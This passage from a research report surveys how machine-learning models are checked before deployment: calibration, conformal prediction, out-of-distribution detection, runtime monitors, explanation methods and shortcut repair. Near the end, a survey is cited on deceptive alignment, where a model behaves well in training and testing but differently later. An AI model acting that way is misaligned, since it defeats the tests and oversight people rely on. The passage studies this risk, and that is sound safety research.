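Here |B_b| is the number of answers in bin b, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. For the 1,000 answers above, the gap is |0.95 − 0.99| = 0.04. If the model also gives 1,000 answers at 70% confidence and 740 are right, that gap is also 0.04, and so is the ECE. The formula counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous. An ECE of 0.04 also sounds small, even though the model's answers at 99% confidence contain five times as many errors as that confidence implies.

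*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration in the networks of that time got worse even as their classification errors fell. The simplest remedy it tested, temperature scaling, was often also the most effective. A classifier calculates a number zᵢ for each label and converts these numbers into probabilities. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes how temperature scaling first divides them all by a positive constant T:

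pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Developers choose the T that best fits held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two labels, a T of about 1.56 turns 99% into 95%, which would correct the model in the example. The label with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. The network therefore has the same accuracy before and after scaling, but different calibration.

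But a single constant can't correct every error. The same T turns 90% into about 80%, even if the model's answers at 90% confidence were already right 90% of the time. The National Academies add that calibration takes little data, but the data must match the conditions in which the system will work. A car can keep recalibrating its predictions of where other vehicles will go, because its sensors detect within seconds where they went. A hospital may have to wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

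Testers need both the ECE and the risk-coverage curve, because good calibration alone isn't enough. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which cases to refer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators introduced it in the 1990s. The simplest version, for a target error rate of 1%, works as follows:

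1. Set aside 999 labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score that is high if the model did badly on it. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the threshold. With n cases and an error target of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
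4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were the right one. Keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.97, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 3%. Suppose a model looking at an X-ray assigns 80% to pneumonia, 15% to heart failure, 4% to a collapsed lung and 1% to healthy. The set contains the three diseases. A larger set indicates more doubt, so a hospital could let the system proceed alone only when the set contains a single label.

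The guarantee comes from counting. If the new case is the same sort of case as the 999 others, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In 990 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the right label with a probability of at least 99%:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here C(X) is the set for input X, and Y is the right label. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states that the guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this condition. The guarantee doesn't require a good model, but a poor one will produce large sets. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) likewise notes that, for models that predict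 numbers, a guarantee is of little use if the predicted range is too wide to inform a decision.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If the sets miss the right label for 45 of 9,000 adults (0.5%) and 55 of 1,000 children (5.5%), the overall error rate is still the guaranteed 1%. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input. Only sets that contain every label would meet such a guarantee.

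A hospital can run the procedure separately for children if it has enough of them. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the set contains every label if (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) is greater than 1, where α is the target error rate and n is the number of calibration cases. For a 1% target, that means fewer than 99 cases. The guarantee also averages over the different calibration cases the hospital could have collected, so the true error rate for any one threshold can differ from the target. With 999 cases, it will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

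### A pass-or-fail test

Someone still has to decide what calibration score is good enough. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) argues that a safety specification needs a clear decision to accept or reject. The paper deals mainly with models that predict a quantity, such as a robot's distance from a cliff edge, and a range around it. If the range is too narrow, the robot may drive over the edge, whereas a range that is too wide only keeps it further away than necessary.

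One of Valentin's tests therefore rejects only overconfidence. The tester collects N predictions and their outcomes and counts how many outcomes fall inside the model's 90% ranges, its 95% ranges and so on. The model passes if, at every level λ, the share ĉ(λ) of outcomes inside the range satisfies

ĉ(λ) ≥ λ − √(ln(1/α) / 2N) − ε

The square root allows for chance, so the test rejects an acceptable model with probability at most α, usually 5%. The tolerance ε is the amount of overconfidence engineers will accept. Without it, a large enough test would reject even a model with a negligible flaw.

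Valentin tried this on a year of temperature forecasts with a tolerance of two percentage points, and the model passed. The same model failed a standard two-sided test, which rejects any mismatch between forecasts and outcomes, because its forecasts were slightly off in one direction on average. Valentin regards both results as legitimate, since a weather forecaster cares about this bias, while a safety engineer may care only whether the ranges are wide enough. But for a robot near a cliff, a bias towards the edge is more dangerous than a bias away from it, so engineers might want both tests.

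A pass is also limited evidence that a model's ranges are accurate. With 365 forecasts, the allowance for chance is 6.4 points, so a model can pass with only 82% of outcomes inside its 90% ranges. It can also pass with 34 outcomes outside its 99% ranges, when fewer than four would be expected. Reducing the allowance to one point would take about 15,000 forecasts. An engineer who relies on the 99% ranges should test that level alone, as Valentin's framework allows. With no tolerance, eight outcomes outside those ranges would then be enough to reject the model at the 5% significance level.

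### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 medical questions, with 80% confidence in each answer. It is right on 350 of 500 questions about drugs (70%) and 450 of 500 about anatomy (90%). Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is overconfident about drugs. Scoring the two subjects separately would reveal this, but only if someone thought of dividing the questions that way.

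*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes an automatic way to look for such groups. The method scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracts the model's confidence. A second network is trained to place inputs close together if these differences tend to be similar, and the differences are averaged among neighbours. A negative average means the model is overconfident in that region. On artificial data with known regions, the estimates closely matched the true values (a correlation of 0.95).

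The researchers then tested 12 language models on four benchmarks, including one of medical exam questions. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test cases on average. Temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often made it worse in regions where it had been good. Correcting each region separately worked better.

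In the other 30 combinations the gap was smaller, so a good overall score isn't always misleading. The study used base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots, so the results may differ for finished products. The method also doesn't show why a region is miscalibrated.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns probabilities only to the labels it was trained on. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads photographs of the retina. Staff may accidentally send it a picture of the outside of the eye or a chest X-ray, and a classifier with no way to reject the image will still output a retinal diagnosis, perhaps with high confidence. Novelty detection aims to recognise such inputs. A typical detector uses the classifier's confidence, or the distance between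 the network's internal representation of an input and those of the training images, and rejects inputs beyond some threshold.

Novel objects that resemble familiar ones are much harder to detect than a chest X-ray among retinal photographs should be. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built the test described in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* from 655 ImageNet photographs that are labelled as one of its 1,000 categories but belong to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The researchers combined eight image classifiers with 21 methods for detecting novel images, and set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Even the best combination accepted 64.4% of the novel ones. If 10 of 10,000 images were novel, such a detector would flag three or four of them, along with about 500 familiar images.

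Four of the classifiers had almost the same accuracy (89.1% to 89.3%), but with the best detector for each, they accepted between 68.7% and 73.3% of the novel images. The choice of test images mattered far more. One classifier, again with the best detector for each set, accepted 1.2% of the novel images in a set of plant photographs and 65.0% of those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k are unusually hard, since people had already mislabelled them, so these figures don't predict how often a detector would fail in a hospital or on a road. The figures are still relevant to such uses because, for example, a rare disease may look much like a common one.

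Models that match pictures to text did better when the researchers gave them a computer-generated list of things that resemble the known categories. With this list, the best model accepted 51.3% of the novel images. When the list was instead the correct names of the novel objects, the best model accepted only 6.0%. The model could therefore distinguish most of these objects from the known categories, but a developer would have to know in advance what the objects were.

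Developers often tune a detector on examples of novel images, which can make it look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares two ways of testing such detectors. The first tunes the detector on half of a collection of novel images and scores it on the other half. The second tunes it on several collections and scores it on a different one. The table shows average AUCs as percentages, where 50 is chance.

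| Detector | ImageNet models: same collection | ImageNet models: unseen collection | CIFAR-100 models: same collection | CIFAR-100 models: unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning on novel images | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear fit to all the network's features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the largest gain disappeared on new collections. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the detector that scored highest on familiar collections did worse on new ones than an untuned detector. The top-scoring detector had learned to recognise particular collections, much as the pneumonia model learned to recognise hospitals. Tuning did no harm when developers adjusted only one constant on a separate validation collection.

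Testing on unseen collections is stricter, but it can't show how a detector will perform in use. As the National Academies explain, any estimate assumes that the novelties in the test are representative of those the system will encounter later, and nobody can check this before deployment. Collecting better examples doesn't solve this, because once developers find a new kind of object, they usually train the model on it, so it is no longer novel.

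A detector can also miss novel inputs because a network learns only the features that help with its training task. A network trained to tell cars from lorries may represent size and shape but ignore flashing lights, and the detector would then treat an ambulance like any other van. Training on more varied data makes such gaps less likely but can't rule them out. The National Academies therefore want developers to keep collecting novel cases after deployment and retrain the system on them.

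### Checking the system while it runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model during use and can reject its input or answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three types and built one of each for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft:

| Type of monitor | What it checks | Runway example |
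|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Whether the system is working in its intended conditions | The aircraft's position and angle must suit a normal approach |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | The picture's brightness, saturation, detail and edges must not be extreme |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether the model is behaving as it does when it is right | The network's internal values must resemble those behind its correct training answers |

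Each type of monitor can catch problems that the others miss. Fog changes the picture but not the aircraft's position, so a monitor that checks only position will miss it. In this example, the operational domain required clear daylight, but the data did not record the weather, so the domain monitor could not check that condition. The model can also give a wrong answer for an ordinary-looking picture, and only the out-of-model-scope monitor has a chance of catching that error.

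Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by how many wrong answers it stops, how many it lets through and how many correct answers it rejects. All three matter because a monitor that rejected every answer would stop all the wrong ones but leave the pilot without a runway detector.

Valentin's paper describes a monitor that tests for overconfidence over time. It keeps a running number that starts at 1, rises when a robot's true position falls outside the predicted range and drops slightly when it falls inside. An alarm goes off if the number exceeds 20. If the model is calibrated, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the robot runs. In simulations, the robot drifted in a way that its software did not account for. The alarm went off in none of the 20 runs at the lowest drift speed, 3 of 20 at twice that speed and 9 of 20 at four times that speed. The monitor also needs the robot's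 true position, which may not be available outside a simulation.

Detecting a problem is useful only if the system then responds safely. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes two monitors for automated vehicles, one that compares the outputs of different perception models and one that looks for unfamiliar scenes. Both worked in initial tests, but the tests were qualitative and examined each monitor separately. The researchers had not yet validated the automatic switch to a simpler backup system.

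Monitors also have drawbacks. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on critical machine-learning systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Some didn't know which confidence measure to use or how it related to correct behaviour. One said that a car has little computing power to spare for a monitor, and that a second check also rejects some correct detections. Another objected to using an unproven model and relying on the monitor for safety, arguing that both should contribute to safety.

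## Can explanation methods reveal faulty reasoning before deployment?

The checks described so far rely almost entirely on a model's outputs, so they can expose a shortcut only if some test case triggers it. Explanation methods are meant to show what a model's answer depends on. If they worked well, a developer could discover that Hospital A's model relies on the scanner mark without suspecting it first.

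### What an explanation would have to achieve

Lee and colleagues point out that models with identical behaviour can compute their answers differently. They see three uses for examining a model's internal workings. A developer who already knows of a fault could find its cause and repair it. An evaluator could detect unsound reasoning behind answers that look correct. Researchers could also predict which inputs will cause failures before anyone has seen one.

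For these uses, they want explanations to meet the standards of a scientific claim. An explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. "This unit makes the model answer 'pneumonia' when the mark is present" meets this standard, because a researcher can switch the unit off and see whether the answer changes. "The model looks at the lungs" is too vague to test. An explanation must also be reproducible, meaning that the method finds the same mechanism when someone repeats the analysis or changes the inputs. Finally, it must predict what the model will do under new conditions.

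The paper illustrates prediction with its imaginary translation model. In this example, nobody has thought of gender bias yet, but a researcher finds that the model's internal representations of professions and of gender are entangled. The researcher can then predict that the model will make mistakes about female doctors, and write sentences about them as a stress test to check.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards:

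| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (split a network's internal values into simpler parts) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks (make a network predict named features before it answers) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights (show how strongly a language model draws on each word) | No | No | No |
| Probing (tests whether internal values contain a piece of information) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

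The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on an experiment. The ratings don't cover counterfactual images or most kinds of attribution map, which other researchers have tested directly.

### How the main methods work

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the attribution method that produced the heatmaps of the horse photographs. It starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the rule, which can be written as

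R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i, in the layer below, to unit j. The method divides each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. Suppose the score for pneumonia is 6, of which one unit supplied 4 and another 2. A pixel that supplied three-quarters of the first unit's input and half of the second's receives a relevance of 3 + 1 = 4. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the original 6. A heatmap shows them as colours.

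Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that such maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and that they can't highlight the absence of a feature. In the Hospital A example, a missing mark is strong evidence of health, but a map could at most highlight an empty corner.

Thousands of heatmaps are too many for a person to study one by one. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which revealed the blue borders around aeroplanes, calculates a heatmap for every image and clusters the maps by similarity. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one strategy the model uses. A subject expert then examines the clusters and decides which strategies are sound.

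A heatmap shows where a model responds, but not what it responds to. Concept activation vectors test for a named concept, such as a ruler in a photograph of skin:

1. Collect images of one class, some with a ruler and some without.
2. Run them through the network and record the internal values, a, at one layer.
3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of values, and take the direction v perpendicular to it.
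4. Calculate how fast the model's score f changes as the internal values move in that direction: S = ∇ₐ f(a) · v.

If S is large, the score is sensitive to rulers. But the researcher has to name the concept and find examples of it, so this method can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck, a network that predicts named features and bases its answer only on them. An expert who sees a wrongly predicted feature can correct it, and the answer changes accordingly. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which such corrections significantly improved a model of knee osteoarthritis. But experts must choose and label the features, and their list often can't be reused for another task or even another dataset.

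To make a counterfactual image, a program alters a picture as little as possible until the model gives a different answer. A person then compares the two versions to see what changed. Delzer and Bender show this for a model that detects smiles. One of their altered pictures has a new smile, but another has the same mouth and a bolder watermark in the corner, which suggests that the model relies on the watermark. The program needs a second model that generates realistic pictures, because otherwise it may flip the answer just by adding invisible noise, as adversarial attacks do.

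### What heatmaps respond to

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps by replacing the learned parameters of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what a network has learned should then change completely. Maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained model. Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the test.

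In 2022, Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they don't know about. They trained models that demonstrably relied on planted signals, then applied attribution maps, concept methods and a technique that ranks training examples by influence. The methods were ineffective when users didn't know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also highlighted planted signals when the model didn't use them.

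In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) investigated what the maps do respond to. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, the watermark appeared on half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

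The models trained on the first version used the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The models trained on the second version scored 0.89 with or without watermarks. If heatmaps show what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out much more for the first group than for the second.

The researchers tried five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, on test pictures with and without the watermark. For all the models, pixels in the watermark area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about average importance when it wasn't. Across these two groups of models, the presence of the watermark explained 61–70% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the model had learned the watermark as a shortcut explained only 2–3%.

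The maps gave the watermark even more importance for models trained without watermarks. This is weaker evidence against the maps, because the watermark did affect those models, lowering their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one. Even a model that has learned to ignore the watermark may have to use its pixels, for example to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. A map could therefore correctly mark these pixels as important without helping a developer tell a shortcut from a harmless correction.

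Two of the five methods also produced maps that depended on an arbitrary choice of numerical code for brightness, which is harder to defend. The team reversed the code so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But the two methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, whichever way the model had been trained.

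Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made whole pictures lighter or darker. They used only one type of network and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They ignored whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, and maps that keep this information might separate the two groups of models better. Their results suggest that the heatmap alone would not have been good evidence for the finding about the horse classifier, but that finding still holds because Lapuschkin's team confirmed it by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere.

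### When the explanation looks right

*Preemptively pruning Clever-Hans strategies in deep neural networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2024) shows that a model can still rely on a shortcut after a user has accepted its explanations. A doctor might approve such a model, for example, after looking at a few dozen heatmaps and seeing that they all highlight the lungs.

One reason users can miss a shortcut is that it may not appear in the images they check. Suppose a misleading mark appears on 1% of images. A doctor who checks 50 randomly chosen heatmaps has a 61% chance of seeing none with the mark (0.99⁵⁰). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the doctor would need to check about 300, and would still have to recognise the mark as a problem.

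Another reason follows from the watermark experiment. Brain lesions often stand out from the tissue around them, as Clark and colleagues note, so a method that favours conspicuous structures will often highlight the lesion. The map then matches what the doctor expects, whether or not the model relies on the lesion.

Linhardt and colleagues propose a precaution that doesn't require anyone to find the shortcut. It weakens the parts of a model's behaviour that the approved explanations didn't cover. In their experiments, this greatly reduced reliance on hidden shortcuts and raised accuracy on new data. But a rare disease may also be missing from the images a doctor reviewed, so the precaution could weaken the model's response to that disease.

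### Searching the network for concepts

Heatmaps describe one image at a time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool intended to check a network part by part, as engineers check an aeroplane. For each internal unit, the tool collects the image patches that activate the unit most strongly and passes them to a model such as CLIP, which matches pictures to text. It averages that model's outputs to describe the unit, so a user can type "watermark" and find the units whose descriptions are closest. The tool also estimates how much each unit contributes to an answer.

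The team used it on a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Among the units that mattered for "ox", some responded to horns or rough fur, but others responded to palm trees, carts or Indian people. Many of the training photographs for "ox" showed the animals working in fields. In all 26 categories the team checked, it found units that mattered but didn't match any valid concept.

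Finding such a unit doesn't show how much harm it does, so Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures with the suspicious features but no ox. When a picture had only one of these features, the score for "ox" was nearly always lower than for real oxen (AUC above 0.98). When pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. An auditor could not have learned from the list of units alone that the features were mostly harmless individually but misleading together.

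The researchers then examined a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Some units responded to signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to plasters and reddish skin, which counted strongly towards "not melanoma", or to rulers, which counted slightly more towards melanoma. The researchers tried two separate repairs, removing 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output and retraining the network on images with artefacts added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

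Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. With the 40 units removed, a reddish tint still reduced accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. The network must have carried information about skin colour in units that the audit had not marked as suspicious. If the team had checked only that the suspicious units were gone, it would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

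The tool's search may also miss a concept if the model that describes the units doesn't recognise it. Some units respond to several unrelated things, which makes any single description misleading. Dreyer and colleagues found this problem in VGG-16, an older network with the same design as their melanoma model.

### Sparse autoencoders and language models

Units with several roles are common in language models, where researchers often use sparse autoencoders to separate the roles. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld (2026), describes how they work. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each set of internal values a as a sum

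a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

in which nearly all of the coefficients c are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few directions. It doesn't reward directions that make sense to people, although many of them do.

A person or another model still has to work out what each direction represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most, writing a label, and checking how well the label predicts the activations on other text. Šekrst and Geld point out that this check can't distinguish a correct label from one that only correlates with it in the available text. The label can therefore fail on new data for the same reason as a model that relies on a shortcut.

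Lee and colleagues describe how researchers found a direction in a model's internal values that represented refusal to answer in chat conversations, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Pushing the internal values along a labelled direction can also have unwanted side effects. For these reasons, Lee and colleagues don't consider the method reliable enough for repairing models.

The best check of an explanation is to change the model's internal state and see whether the output changes as predicted. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This change would have been unlikely if their account of the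 intermediate step had been wrong. But the analysis took a lot of work for a single question, and the team found the features in a simplified copy of the model.

Anthropic has since developed natural language autoencoders, which avoid most of this work. One copy of a model describes an internal state in English, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. In tests on three Claude models, the second copy recovered about 60–80% of the variation in the internal states. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state without being accurate about what the state does.

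These descriptions have still helped researchers trace a fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. According to the descriptions, the model was treating one such user as Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. The fault was already visible in the outputs, and the researchers could confirm the explanation by looking at the data.

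### Repairing a model with explanations

Delzer and Bender tested whether explanations help to remove a shortcut once a model has learned it. They used small datasets in which the shortcut agreed with the right answer in nearly all cases, as can happen in medicine. One dataset, Camelyon17, has microscope images of lymph node tissue, with and without breast cancer, from two hospitals. The hospitals' images differ in colour, and the researchers chose 1,000 so that colour usually indicated cancer. In the version where colour usually matched the right answer for tissue both with and without cancer, a network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but only 9.2% of the test images in the group where it did worst, for which colour was misleading.

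The comparison covered five methods of repair:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the most errors.
- P-ClArC finds the concept vector for the shortcut and removes that direction from the network's internal values.
- RR-ClArC uses the same kind of vector but retrains the network to be less sensitive to it.
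- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactual images and asks an expert whether each one really belongs to the new class. If only the shortcut has changed, the image goes into the training data with its original label.

The first two don't use explanations. The table shows the lowest accuracy of any group in each test set, in per cent. In "symmetric" versions, the shortcut agrees with the label for 98% of the images in both classes. In "asymmetric" versions, one class is split evenly. The last row averages the nine results above it.

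| Task (shortcut) | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Same, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Same, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
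| Same, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17 (colour), symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Same, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

Two of the methods that use explanations, RR-ClArC and CFKD, have the highest averages, but their results on microscope images are less favourable. On two of the three microscope tasks, a method that doesn't use explanations did best for the worst-served group, although the follicle test had only about 150 images, and one or two of them may account for the difference there. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, accuracy for the worst-served group was lower with CFKD than with no repair. The researchers couldn't find out why, because judging the altered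 images requires expertise in tissue samples.

CFKD also had help that a hospital wouldn't have, because its "expert" was a separate network trained on data without the shortcut. A developer with such a network could use it instead. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures for each set of 1,000 images. Delzer and Bender both helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

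The other four methods required labels showing which images contained the shortcut. The researchers supplied these labels for the results in the table, then tried to produce them with SpRAy, as a developer might. On four of the nine datasets, the resulting labels were too poor to use. In one version of the smiling task, SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have had 10, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for.

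Repairs based on these labels could lower accuracy for the worst-served group. After repair with RR-ClArC, that group's accuracy was 34.7% on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17 and 45.8% on the follicle images, both lower than with no repair.

Some of SpRAy's mistakes would interest an auditor because they may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue from one hospital. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. The researchers had no labels to check whether these were real shortcuts.

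Choosing the best repair was also difficult. In every dataset except the follicle one, the smallest groups had only two validation images each, so a poor repair could look perfect by luck. Even with explanations, developers need enough test cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer to tell whether a repair worked.

### When looking inside adds something

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It argues that behavioural tests can miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would act differently later. More test cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, but examining the model's internal state might. The survey also says it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to do so.

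A simple medical model can also have a fault that the available test data can't reveal, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. The researchers found that rule by reading it in a model designed to be readable. There is much weaker evidence that explanations of ordinary neural networks can reveal such faults.

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of examining a model's internals, and they leave open when understanding the internals is necessary. The melanoma network shows how false confidence can arise. The description of its suspicious units was useful, but only a test with tinted images revealed that it was incomplete.

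The evidence supports using explanations to look for possible shortcuts and to trace the cause of known faults, as long as someone then changes the input or the network and measures the effect. If a heatmap highlights a ruler, the developer can add rulers to several hundred images and count how many diagnoses change. A heatmap that highlights only the lesion gives the developer no such feature to test, and it isn't good evidence that the model has no shortcut.

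## Is good measured performance enough without checking the reasoning?

Some philosophers and doctors think hospitals shouldn't insist on explanations of a model's reasoning. They would trust a model that performs well enough in thorough tests, even if nobody can say how it reaches its answers.

### The argument from medicine

The view that good measured performance is enough draws on how doctors already treat patients. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and how lithium steadies a patient's mood is still uncertain. Doctors use both drugs because patients who take them do better. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument: if medicine accepts drugs on this kind of evidence, it should judge machine-learning models by the same standard and tolerate as much uncertainty about how they work.

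Doctors have also had plausible explanations for why a treatment should work, and discovered only by measuring outcomes that they were wrong. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking out more tissue made a cancer less likely to return. Trials later found that women lived just as long after smaller operations. In another case, American researchers gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to smokers and asbestos workers to prevent lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed 28% more lung cancers than the others.

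The last premise is that making a model explainable can reduce its accuracy. Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people with cancer. An opaque model finds 9,000 of the cancers and a readable one finds 8,700. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses 300 more cancers, so it needs some benefit to offset them.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanation methods. They doubt that current methods can support decisions about individual patients. They consider rigorous internal and external validation a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. They still see some use for these methods, and in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*,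 Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit systems and catch their flaws.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the view a philosophical basis. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Applied to software, it means that a doctor can be justified in believing a program's recommended dose of chemotherapy because the program is reliable, without being able to follow its calculations. The paper takes over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

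- comparison of the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or some incidental simplification
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts in the field

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could provide a firmer basis. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, users have to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to understand. This objection is weaker against experiments. Lapuschkin's team pasted a tag onto a picture of a car and the model's answer changed to "horse", which showed that the tag mattered without relying on a heatmap.

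Even a justified belief in a model's prediction doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that reliably predicts dangerous infections in premature babies. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to be safe, and the program's reliability doesn't show which choice is better.

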